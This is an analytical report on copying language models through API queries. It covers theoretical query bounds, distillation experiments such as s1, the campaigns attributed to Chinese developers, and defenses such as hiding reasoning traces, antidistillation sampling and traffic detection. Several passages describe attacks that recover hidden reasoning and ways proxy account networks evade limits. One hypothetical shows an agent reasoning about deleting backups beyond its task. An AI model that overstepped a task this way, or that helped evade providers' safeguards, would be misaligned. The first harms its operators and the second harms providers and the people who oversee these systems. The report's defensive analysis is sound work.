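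Even when it worked, the method recovered only the model's last matrix. In LLaMA 65B, with a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that matrix holds about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

### A lower bound for the whole model

A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries for recovering everything, whatever method the copier uses. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains about 1.1 trillion bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer carries at most about 16,600. If the copier knows nothing about the parameters in advance, recovering every bit takes at least

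1.12 × 10¹² / 16,600 ≈ 67 million answers.

The true number would be much higher, if it exists at all. A token carries 16.6 bits only when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and real text is far more predictable. If the copier could already predict the answers well enough that each token added only one bit on average, the minimum would rise to about 1.1 billion answers. Part of that information would be the randomness of sampling, which reveals nothing about the parameters. Some parameter bits never affect the output, so no number of answers would reveal them. Even with enough information, the copier would still have to compute the parameters from it, which nobody knows how to do for a model of this kind.

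Log-probabilities are so valuable because they reduce the minimum number of answers a copier needs. By the same arithmetic, if an API returned all 100,000 of them for every token, at 16 bits each, the minimum would fall from 67 million answers to about 700. The rank argument raises it to about 8,500, because with a hidden dimension of 8,192, a copier who already knows the last layer learns only about 8,192 independent numbers per token. These are lower bounds, and no known method comes near them.

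The bound is of little use for estimating how many queries it takes to copy behavior, because it assumes a copier who starts with no knowledge and wants to copy the whole model. Suppose a restaurant makes its curry from one of 1,024 published recipes. A rival who has all the recipes can identify the right one from ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers, however long the recipe is, because each answer halves the list, while someone without them would need the whole text. A student model is like the first rival because its developer has already trained it on a huge amount of text, so it can write grammatical sentences, state facts and program before it receives any of the teacher's answers. A copier who only wants the student to solve equations also doesn't need to find out how the teacher writes poetry.

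### Copying behavior

The closer a copy has to match the original model's outputs, the more queries each further improvement takes. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters using the probabilities it returned. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs. Ten times as many queries raised agreement to 99.96%. Matching networks of this type on every input tested took 54,100 queries on average.

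That approach does not extend to language models, which are far larger and have a more complicated structure. Theorists have instead looked for regularities in a model's outputs that would let a copier infer most of the model's behavior from a small part of it.

One such regularity is the low rank of another matrix, which has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of the continuation given the beginning. The matrix is enormous, but its rows may be closely related. For example, a simple text generator might always be in one of two hidden states, formal or casual. A beginning affects what comes next only by changing how likely each state is, so every row is a mixture of a formal row and a casual row, and the matrix has a rank of at most 2. To copy the generator, it is enough to learn these two rows and how each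 new token changes the mixture.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that this works whenever the table has exactly low rank. Their copier submits a beginning and receives one randomly sampled continuation, so it needs only text. The number of queries grows polynomially (no faster than a fixed power) with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η, where η is the largest allowed total variation distance between the copy and the original. Nobody has shown that a modern language model's table has exactly low rank.

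The evidence is better for an approximate version that uses logits instead of probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of logits had approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts. A model's answers to different prompts evidently contain much of the same information about the model.

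In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) used this observation to prove that their algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank from a polynomial number of queries. In each query, the copier chooses any text and receives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. Choosing the text matters because even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain patterns that researchers believe no efficient method can learn from random samples.

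The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink like 1/d^C, where d is the rank of the approximation and C is some large constant. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error shrank much more slowly, like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024, compared with about 1.4 if C were 2.

Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy, which had a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper."

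Neither theorem gives a number that an API provider could use. A polynomial bound rules out exponential growth, but the number of queries could still be enormous. Even if it were only the product of the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length, a rank of 4,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and texts of 1,000 tokens would require 400 billion queries. The stronger result also assumes access to complete log-probabilities, which commercial APIs generally don't return. The theorems do show that the number of parameters need not determine how many queries it takes to copy a model's behavior, so a very large model with simple structure in its outputs could take fewer queries to copy than a smaller one without it.

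### Teaching a student one skill

Published experiments give some idea of how many queries it takes to copy a single skill. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly about mathematics, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded failed requests, badly formatted items, and questions that either of two existing models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring those with longer traces.

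They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, the model solved 8 before training and 15 afterward. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it continue reasoning each time it would have stopped, but that technique doesn't use the teacher.

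The careful selection mattered more than dataset size. A student trained on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool solved 11 of the 30 problems. One trained on the whole pool of about 59,000 solved 16, only one more than the student trained on the selected 1,000. With 30 problems, a difference of one could easily be chance.

The traces didn't all have to be correct, either. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples merely activated this ability. The dataset's small size fits this explanation. Even if every trace were 10,000 tokens long, the dataset would carry at most about 170 million bits, or 0.03% of the 512 billion bits in the student's parameters.

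Building a training dataset can take many more queries than the dataset has examples. The teacher's API received about 59,000 requests for a dataset of 1,000 examples. The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the two existing models' attempts at more than 50,000 questions, which would be roughly 100,000 more requests if each attempt was graded separately. A provider who saw only the grading requests would have seen no reasoning traces.

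DeepSeek used far more data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained six students with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was ordinary distillation with no API limits. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, by the company's account, these students outperformed small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

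The table compares students of the same size. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 PhD-level science questions. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are students that other groups released.

| Student or training data | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
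| s1 pool, random selection | Gemini | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| s1 pool, careful selection | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| s1 pool, everything | Gemini | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

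*Muennighoff and colleagues compiled or measured all the scores. The three s1 rows come from a comparison that capped the length of the reasoning.*

More data seems to help, but with sharply diminishing returns. The first 1,000 selected examples added 23 percentage points on AIME. DeepSeek's student used 800 times as many examples and scored another 23 points higher, but it also had a different teacher and started from a different version of Qwen2.5-32B. The teacher and the choice of data matter too, as the two students trained on 17,000 examples scored 20 points apart.

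Open datasets have kept growing. The OpenThoughts collections listed in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* grew from 114,000 examples to 1 million and then 1.2 million. A small curated set can produce a large first improvement, but the best published student models used hundreds of thousands of examples or more. All these figures come from subjects with checkable answers and may not carry over to skills such as running a long software project.

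### Style without ability

Distillation can also change how a student writes without making it more capable. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined early attempts to imitate ChatGPT with open models. The students picked up its style and persona and followed instructions better, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid reviewers who compared their answers with ChatGPT's had trouble seeing this gap, because a confident, well-organized answer looks convincing even when it is wrong.

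The s1 and DeepSeek students clearly did become better at solving problems, but unlike earlier students, they learned from long reasoning traces, which show how to reach an answer, and started from much stronger base models. The 2023 study had already pointed to the base model as the main constraint, concluding that one group can easily imitate another's behavior if their base models are equally capable. This is consistent with Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation that a few examples activate an ability the student already has. If they are right, the same 1,000 traces would do little for a model that had never learned the underlying mathematics.

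Distillation can still fail when the student starts from a stronger model. In 2026, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students using four base models with 1.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, three teachers and two sets of prompts. Only 19 outperformed the model they started from, and the other five gained nothing measurable from training on a capable teacher's outputs. So even when an auditor proves that distillation took place, the student's ability may have come from somewhere else.

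### Could the reported campaigns matter?

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The dispute is over whether that many exchanges could substantially improve a model that is already close to the best in the world, and the published numbers are consistent with either answer.

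One reason to think the campaigns could matter is their size. Even the smallest had 150 times as many exchanges as s1 had training examples, and the largest was 16 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to train its own student models. Anthropic also says they concentrated on the skills that set Claude apart, such as coding, tool use and carrying out long tasks.

Copiers can also use queries to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, rather than answers to imitate. Anthropic describes copiers who generate tens of thousands of unique tasks this way. If a teacher writes 20,000 programming tasks with automatic tests, one per query, and the student attempts each task 50 times, the student gets a million practice attempts from 20,000 queries. The student learns from its own successes and may eventually surpass the teacher, so comparing the number of queries with the size of an imitation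 dataset can understate the queries' value.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which also suggests that the outputs made a meaningful difference. Anthropic concludes that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models." It uses this conclusion to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Its report does not compare models trained with and without Claude's outputs.

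One counterargument is that published gains come from students far behind their teachers. The s1 student started at 27% on AIME and learned from a model that scored 60%. A company whose model already scores close to the teacher has less to learn from a typical answer. The s1 student also solved only one more problem when trained on about 59 times as many examples. And a model can learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

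The smallest campaign, DeepSeek's, also had several purposes. According to Anthropic, its exchanges included reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and rewriting responses to politically sensitive questions. Grading 30 versions of a model on 5,000 questions would use 150,000 exchanges and produce no worked solutions to imitate. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers, which fits either a companywide program or a few people running experiments.

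The s1 dataset changed its student's performance a great deal, despite being a tiny share of the student's training data. 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would be a larger share, though they make only 150 million tokens and developers train their base models on trillions. The effect depends on how much the examples add to what the student can already do, so their small share of the training data is a weaker reason for skepticism.

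150,000 exchanges could plausibly improve a particular skill but seem unlikely to explain the overall strength of a frontier model. The case is stronger for 13 million exchanges focused on coding and tool use. That is more than ten times the largest OpenThoughts collection, and nobody has shown that returns in those skills diminish as quickly as they did on competition mathematics. Measuring the exchanges' contribution directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the collected outputs. Only a company that holds the outputs could do that, and the companies Anthropic accused have little reason to publish the result.

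## What changes when the outputs are obscured

The query counts so far are for a copier who receives the teacher's outputs unaltered. Providers increasingly withhold or change some of those outputs. They can round or withhold log-probabilities, hide the reasoning trace or send only a summary, give altered answers to suspected copiers, or make the model write text that is less useful for training a student model. These measures make copying harder, in some cases much harder. They don't prevent it as long as the answers stay useful, because an answer that solves a customer's problem also works as a training example.

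### Processing can't add information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what a copier can learn from obscured outputs. Let W be whatever the copier wants to know about the teacher, Y the teacher's full output, and Z the version that the provider sends. The mutual information I(W; Y) is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about W. If the provider computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with some randomness added, then

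I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y).

Obscured outputs can't reveal anything about a model that the original outputs don't, because anyone with the originals could obscure them in the same way. Processing two models' outputs in the same way also can't increase the KL divergence between them, so it never makes the models easier to tell apart. Obscuring therefore deprives both auditors and copiers of information.

The inequality allows Z to keep nearly all of the information or almost none. It also doesn't determine how easily a student can use what is left. For example, a short textbook chapter written entirely from a mathematician's notebooks can teach a beginner more than the complete notebooks.

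A provider would like to remove the parts of its outputs that copiers use without removing the parts that customers need. How well this can work depends on how much those parts overlap, which differs a lot between log-probabilities, reasoning traces and answers.

### Rounding or withholding log-probabilities

If an API rounds its outputs, a copier can only approximate parameters that it could otherwise recover exactly. The two-input lending model described earlier returned 26.9% when both inputs were zero, which gave its constant b as −1. Rounded to a whole percentage, that output becomes 27%, which fits any b between about −1.02 and −0.97. Rounding loses more information near 0% and 100%. The third query now returns 2% instead of 1.8%, so the weight on debt, which is really −3, could be anything from about −3.2 to −2.6. The copier would need more queries to narrow these ranges.

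A copier needs more queries when the API withholds the probabilities altogether. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 97% of the time. If the API returns log-probabilities, the copier can get this figure from one query. A copier who sees only text has to repeat the prompt and count the answers, and measuring the 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 repetitions at 95% confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of queries increased by up to a hundredfold for some classifiers.

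Distillation rarely needs log-probabilities. Training on sampled text gives the student the same average update as training on the full probabilities, but with more random variation, which is why s1 could learn from text alone. Withholding log-probabilities therefore does little to prevent someone from copying a model's skills, although it is a strong defense against recovering its parameters.

Without log-probabilities, honest users lose a way to measure the model's confidence in its answers. An insurer might want a person to review every answer the model gave a probability below 90%, but its software would have to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Auditors can also lose access to log-probabilities, and Rawat and colleagues' test doesn't work on a suspect model whose API returns only text.

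### Hiding or summarizing the reasoning

Reasoning traces contain much more that a student model can use than final answers do. If a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24, its trace might read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408", while its answer is just 408. The teacher could have reached that answer by many methods or memorized it, but a student that trains on the trace can learn a method that applies to other numbers.

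A reasoning trace also carries far more information than a bare answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a bare answer carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A 10,000-token trace carries about 10,000 bits even if each token adds only one bit. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for training a copy.

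O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning traces because customers pay for these tokens and need them to follow what autonomous systems are doing. He concedes that traces aren't always reliable but says they are often the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, an agent told to delete temporary files might start reasoning about which backups it could remove, and someone reading the trace could stop it before it acts. Hiding traces also makes auditing harder, since an attempt to identify a student's teacher from final answers alone can fail.

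A summary restores some of this. It might show that the model split 24 into 20 and 4 but leave out a false start and the check that exposed it. The customer can follow the approach but cannot verify every step.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims for a better compromise by rewriting the trace instead of shortening it. Traces contain a lot of self-talk, which tells a reader little but is hard for a student model to predict. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. A token the student gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to its training loss, compared with 0.1 for a token at 90%. Rewriting can therefore affect a student's training more than a person's understanding. The paper reports that the rewritten traces disrupted distillation and kept their information, according to human judges and measures of wording and meaning.

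### What exact traces add

The value of hiding traces depends on how much more a student learns from them than from the visible outputs. OpenAI published an internal study of this in November 2026. It trained copies of the same pretrained student either on only what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning, or on the teacher's exact traces. The teacher's tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know how much capability useful for cyberattacks would carry over to the student.

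The students first imitated the teacher's work through fine-tuning, and those with exact traces usually did better at this stage. The advantage narrowed after a round of reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the students with exact traces stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computation tested. With less computation, those that had seen only the visible content did better.

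Other accounts make the result sound stronger. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an advantage that "persisted at higher inference budgets" (the computation a model may use to produce an answer). That description agrees with OKdiario's account but leaves out the reversal at lower budgets. O'Shei reports that exact traces did better after both stages of training and doesn't mention the budget.

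OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. That seems fair if the copier has enough computation to let the student model reason at length. For a copier with less computation, the reported results don't suggest that summaries are worse training material.

The reported results don't establish what causes the reversal. One simple possibility is that a student that imitates long traces uses up a small budget before it reaches an answer, while one trained on summaries gets there sooner. Reinforcement learning also lets both students develop ways of reasoning that neither got from the teacher. Whatever the cause, the reversal is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the information in a summary, not the performance of a student trained on it.

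Both groups of students learned from the teacher, so the study measures what exact traces add to an already distilled student. If the gap between the groups is small, students may learn little from the traces, or they may already learn most of what they can from the visible content. Only a comparison with a student that had no teacher could distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for a provider deciding how much to hide.

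### How well the reasoning stays hidden

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* acknowledges that copiers were able to recover hidden traces before providers strengthened their protections in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on how much the new protections help, but each company measured its own systems.

OpenAI used automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Their attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that these figures combine results from six attacking models.

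If attempts succeed independently, the drop in success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% for earlier prompts raises the number of attempts per recovered trace from about two to about 500, a factor of 270. For the current request, the number rises from about four to about 111, a factor of 25. The smaller factor is probably the better guide, because a copier only needs the easier of the two to work.

OpenAI designed this test, and people running a real campaign may be more or less capable than its six attackers. The test also compares two different models, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the API's new restrictions. However, a real copier who needs hundreds of attempts per trace gives the provider hundreds of chances to notice, which the success rate doesn't capture.

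Anthropic's evidence comes from actual copiers instead of simulated ones. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this is measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which Anthropic says is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before."

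A company can count only the extraction it recognizes, so this number would also fall if copiers became harder to notice. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure covers Anthropic's own platform and doesn't show that copiers have given up or stopped using other providers. IBTimes UK relays claims from anonymous sources that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers toward OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser, but no public evidence confirms this. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques.

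Even so, a reduction of this size would matter. Frontier Model Forum says a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain. If a campaign used to collect a million traces, a 90% reduction would leave 100,000, still more than the 59,000 from which s1's developers picked their 1,000 examples. A 99% reduction would leave 10,000. The copier could still pick 1,000 examples from these, but would have much less to choose from, and s1's results depended heavily on careful selection. A copier who wants to improve many skills at once would run short sooner.

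The protections also inconvenience honest developers. Anthropic's API now checks whether software has changed earlier parts of a conversation and, for the affected models and accounts, returns an error if it has. Many applications make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a conversation that has become too long. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers can instead have the API discard the model's earlier reasoning, but this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Customers who switch accounts mid-session in the company's programming tool get a slower, longer response.

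Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, including legitimate ones its filters stop by mistake. The company has also given up income, since it says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers.

### Giving suspected copiers altered answers

A provider could go further and make the answers themselves unreliable. In February 2026, Anthropic listed safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation among its countermeasures. This could include altered answers, but it could equally refer to hidden or summarized reasoning. A simple calculation shows why a provider would hesitate to alter answers.

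Suppose the teacher answers a certain kind of question with "yes" at a rate p, and the provider flips each answer with probability η. The copier then sees "yes" at a rate of

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

If p changes by δ, the rate that the copier sees changes by only (1 − 2η)δ. As with the offers of further help, the number of answers needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. Flipping therefore multiplies the number by about

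1/(1 − 2η)².

This is 1/0.5² = 4 at η = 25% and 1/0.2² = 25 at η = 40%. At η = 50%, the answers are coin tosses, so no number of them is enough.

| Share of answers flipped | Queries multiplied by | Answers needed to tell 55% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,570 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1,940 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2,450 |
| 25% | 4 | 6,300 |
| 40% | 25 | 39,000 |

*The last column uses a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 95%, as before.*

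Flipped answers also mislead the honest users who receive them. If the provider flips 25% of all answers, a pharmacist who asks whether two medicines interact has a one in four chance of getting the wrong answer. The copier can average over thousands of answers, but the pharmacist asks once and acts on the result. If the provider flipped only as many answers as customers would tolerate, perhaps 1%, the copier's costs would rise by only about 4%.

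Altering answers only for suspected copiers limits the harm to the accounts the provider flags. But if a service has a million honest customers and wrongly flags one in a thousand, 1,000 of them will receive sabotaged answers without knowing it. If they received a refusal or an error message instead, they would at least know that something was wrong.

The formula describes fresh, independent errors and works best when the true rate is near 50%. Noise raises a copier's query count more when the teacher always gives the same answer. Without noise, one query is enough to learn that answer, but if each response has a 25% chance of being flipped, a majority vote needs 19 responses to be right 99% of the time. If the provider repeats the same false answer whenever someone asks the same question, a copier can't detect the error by asking again, but neither can an honest user.

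For mathematics and programming, the formula probably overstates the protection. A copier can run a program and discard it if it doesn't work. Wrong answers may not do much damage either, since the s1 student improved a great deal even though the grader rejected nearly half of its training solutions. But those were unintentional mistakes in otherwise sensible reasoning, and errors that a provider designed to mislead could harm the student more.

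### Text that teaches a student less

Antidistillation sampling is an attempt to do this without making the teacher's answers much worse. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token of its reasoning trace. Normally, the teacher picks a token according to its probability P. Their method gives each candidate token the score

log P(token) + λΔ(token)

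and makes the teacher favor tokens with higher scores. Δ estimates how much a student's error on some task would rise if it trained on that token, and λ controls how much weight this gets. The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it calculates Δ with a proxy student, a model of its own that stands in for the real one.

Suppose the teacher could continue a sentence in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If training on the less likely one would harm a student, λΔ might be 0.7 for it and zero for the other. This raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.4 × e^0.7, or about 0.81, and its probability to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.6), or about 57%. A reader would accept either continuation. Over several thousand tokens, many small shifts like this one could produce a trace that still makes sense but is bad for training.

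In a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, coauthor Zico Kolter described a setting where the teacher still solved 80% of the problems. Students trained on its traces reached about 45% accuracy, compared with 62% without the defense. Most of the text looked reasonable, but odd fragments appeared, such as computer protocol codes in a problem about middle school students and money. Honest users would see these fragments too. Kolter expected that copiers could get around the method by filtering.

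Later research has tried to improve on this. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites traces after the teacher has produced them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rewriting reduced students' accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect, so the defense apparently has to change much of the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead changes only the most influential parts of a trace, to keep it coherent and make the changes harder to detect. This matters because copiers can discard traces that look wrong, and they would notice if their student got worse at everything.

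According to *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), unnatural or unhelpful traces are harder to imitate but also make the model less useful to legitimate customers. Readers' and student models' needs overlap less in a trace's wording than in its content, so these methods can make some changes to the wording that hinder students more than readers.

How much these defenses help is uncertain, because researchers have mostly tested them on students that train on the traces unchanged. *The Distillation Game* also tested students that adapt to the defense, and they recovered substantially more capability on two mathematics benchmarks. Against these students, defenses that need a lot of computation lost much of their lead over a simple one that combines the teacher's predictions with a proxy student's during generation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break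 After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some defenses that look effective right after distillation fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with visible content, the protection also weakened at that stage, although the comparison covered a different form of obscuring. A defense tested only against students that don't adapt, and only right after fine-tuning, is probably weaker than it looks.

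### Why useful answers remain training data

A provider can hide a model's reasoning trace completely, but it still has to give customers the answer. If a customer asks for a program that converts bank statements into a spreadsheet, a working program is also a good training example for a student model. The provider could change the program's style or variable names, but it can't remove the solution without removing what the customer paid for. Obscuring outputs therefore can't prevent distillation of skills that are visible in the answers, but it does make distillation more expensive, especially for skills that depend on long reasoning.

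Developers have trained models on answers without the full reasoning behind them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe developers using American models' answers, code and solutions to difficult problems as training material. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* gives an example from the same investigation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that hid its full reasoning from users, and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual examples for training Qwen2.5-72B. The example does not show how much the student model gained from these answers.

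A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. A higher price per answer is therefore a one-time cost. If obscuring raised the cost of a usable answer from 5 cents to 50, a set of 10,000 answers would cost $5,000 instead of $500, which would hardly deter a company that wants one skill. For 13 million answers, the size of the largest campaign Anthropic reported in February 2026, the cost would rise from $650,000 to $6.5 million, and the copier would also have to send far more traffic past the provider's filters.

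## Detecting a copying campaign in query traffic

To detect copying, providers score single requests, then everything one account has sent, then groups of accounts that appear to share an operator. Finally, they try to identify the organization behind the group.

Some requests are suspicious on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, which the company attributes to Alibaba, that added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A classifier that recognizes such prompts can block those requests immediately.

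Other requests give much less evidence of copying. In February 2026, Anthropic published an example prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any consulting firm might send the same prompt. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

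Providers therefore also score behavior over a longer period. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) considers a single request almost useless as evidence and scores whole sessions instead. A session shows, for example, how regular the pauses between requests are. Someone who reads each answer might wait 20 seconds before one request and four minutes before the next, while a script tends to wait about the same time before each request.

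An operator can spread queries over many accounts, but payment, network and timing data can still link them. In the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts with shared payment methods showed identical patterns at coordinated times, as if software were balancing the load among them.

Linking accounts matters because banning them one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to an organization so that it can act against the whole operation.

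Links between accounts often lead only to a reseller. Companies that can't buy access directly use proxy services, which run large numbers of accounts for many clients. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To identify a client, investigators need evidence about the client itself. Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of another campaign matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

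### The reported campaigns

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published counts. Anthropic's are in its reports of February and September 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* relays Google's count, and Tom's Hardware relays OpenAI's.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Queries | Accounts | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
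| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | — | Over 150,000 | — | — |
| | Moonshot | — | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | — |
| | MiniMax | — | Over 13 million | — | — |
| | All three | — | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Google, February 2026 | — | — | Over 100,000 | — | — |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | — | — |
| | Alibaba, peak traffic | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
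| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | — | — |
| | Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | — | — |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | — |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, among others | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 users | 4 |

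*Queries per account are averages, calculated from the published figures and rounded. A dash means that the cited source gives no single figure.*

Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count some queries twice. The rows also measure different things. OpenAI counted attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and it isn't sure that a single actor was behind them. The 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed their requests to Claude.

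### What the counts mean for per-account limits

The simplest defense is to limit the number of requests each account can send. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 requests per account per day. The average account in Anthropic's February total sent about 670 requests in all, so it would never reach the limit. The average account in Moonshot's relay sent 56 in ten days, and OpenAI's 4,000 users averaged two requests a day. To restrict that last group, the provider would have to allow only one request a day, which would make the service useless to everyone else.

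Lower limits make copying more expensive because the copier needs more accounts. At 100 queries per account, collecting 150,000 answers takes 1,500 accounts, and collecting 13 million takes 130,000. But proxy services already operate on that scale. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. By October, Anthropic was describing networks that controlled hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

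Some accounts were used much more heavily than these averages suggest. If Moonshot sent 3.4 million queries through hundreds of accounts, each account sent at least 3,400 on average, about five times the February average for all three companies. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 queries on the peak day alone. A per-account limit could restrict traffic like this, so it is still worth having. The three campaigns had different purposes and durations, so the fall from 670 to 56 to 4 is not evidence of a trend.

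### Testing whether traffic looks ordinary

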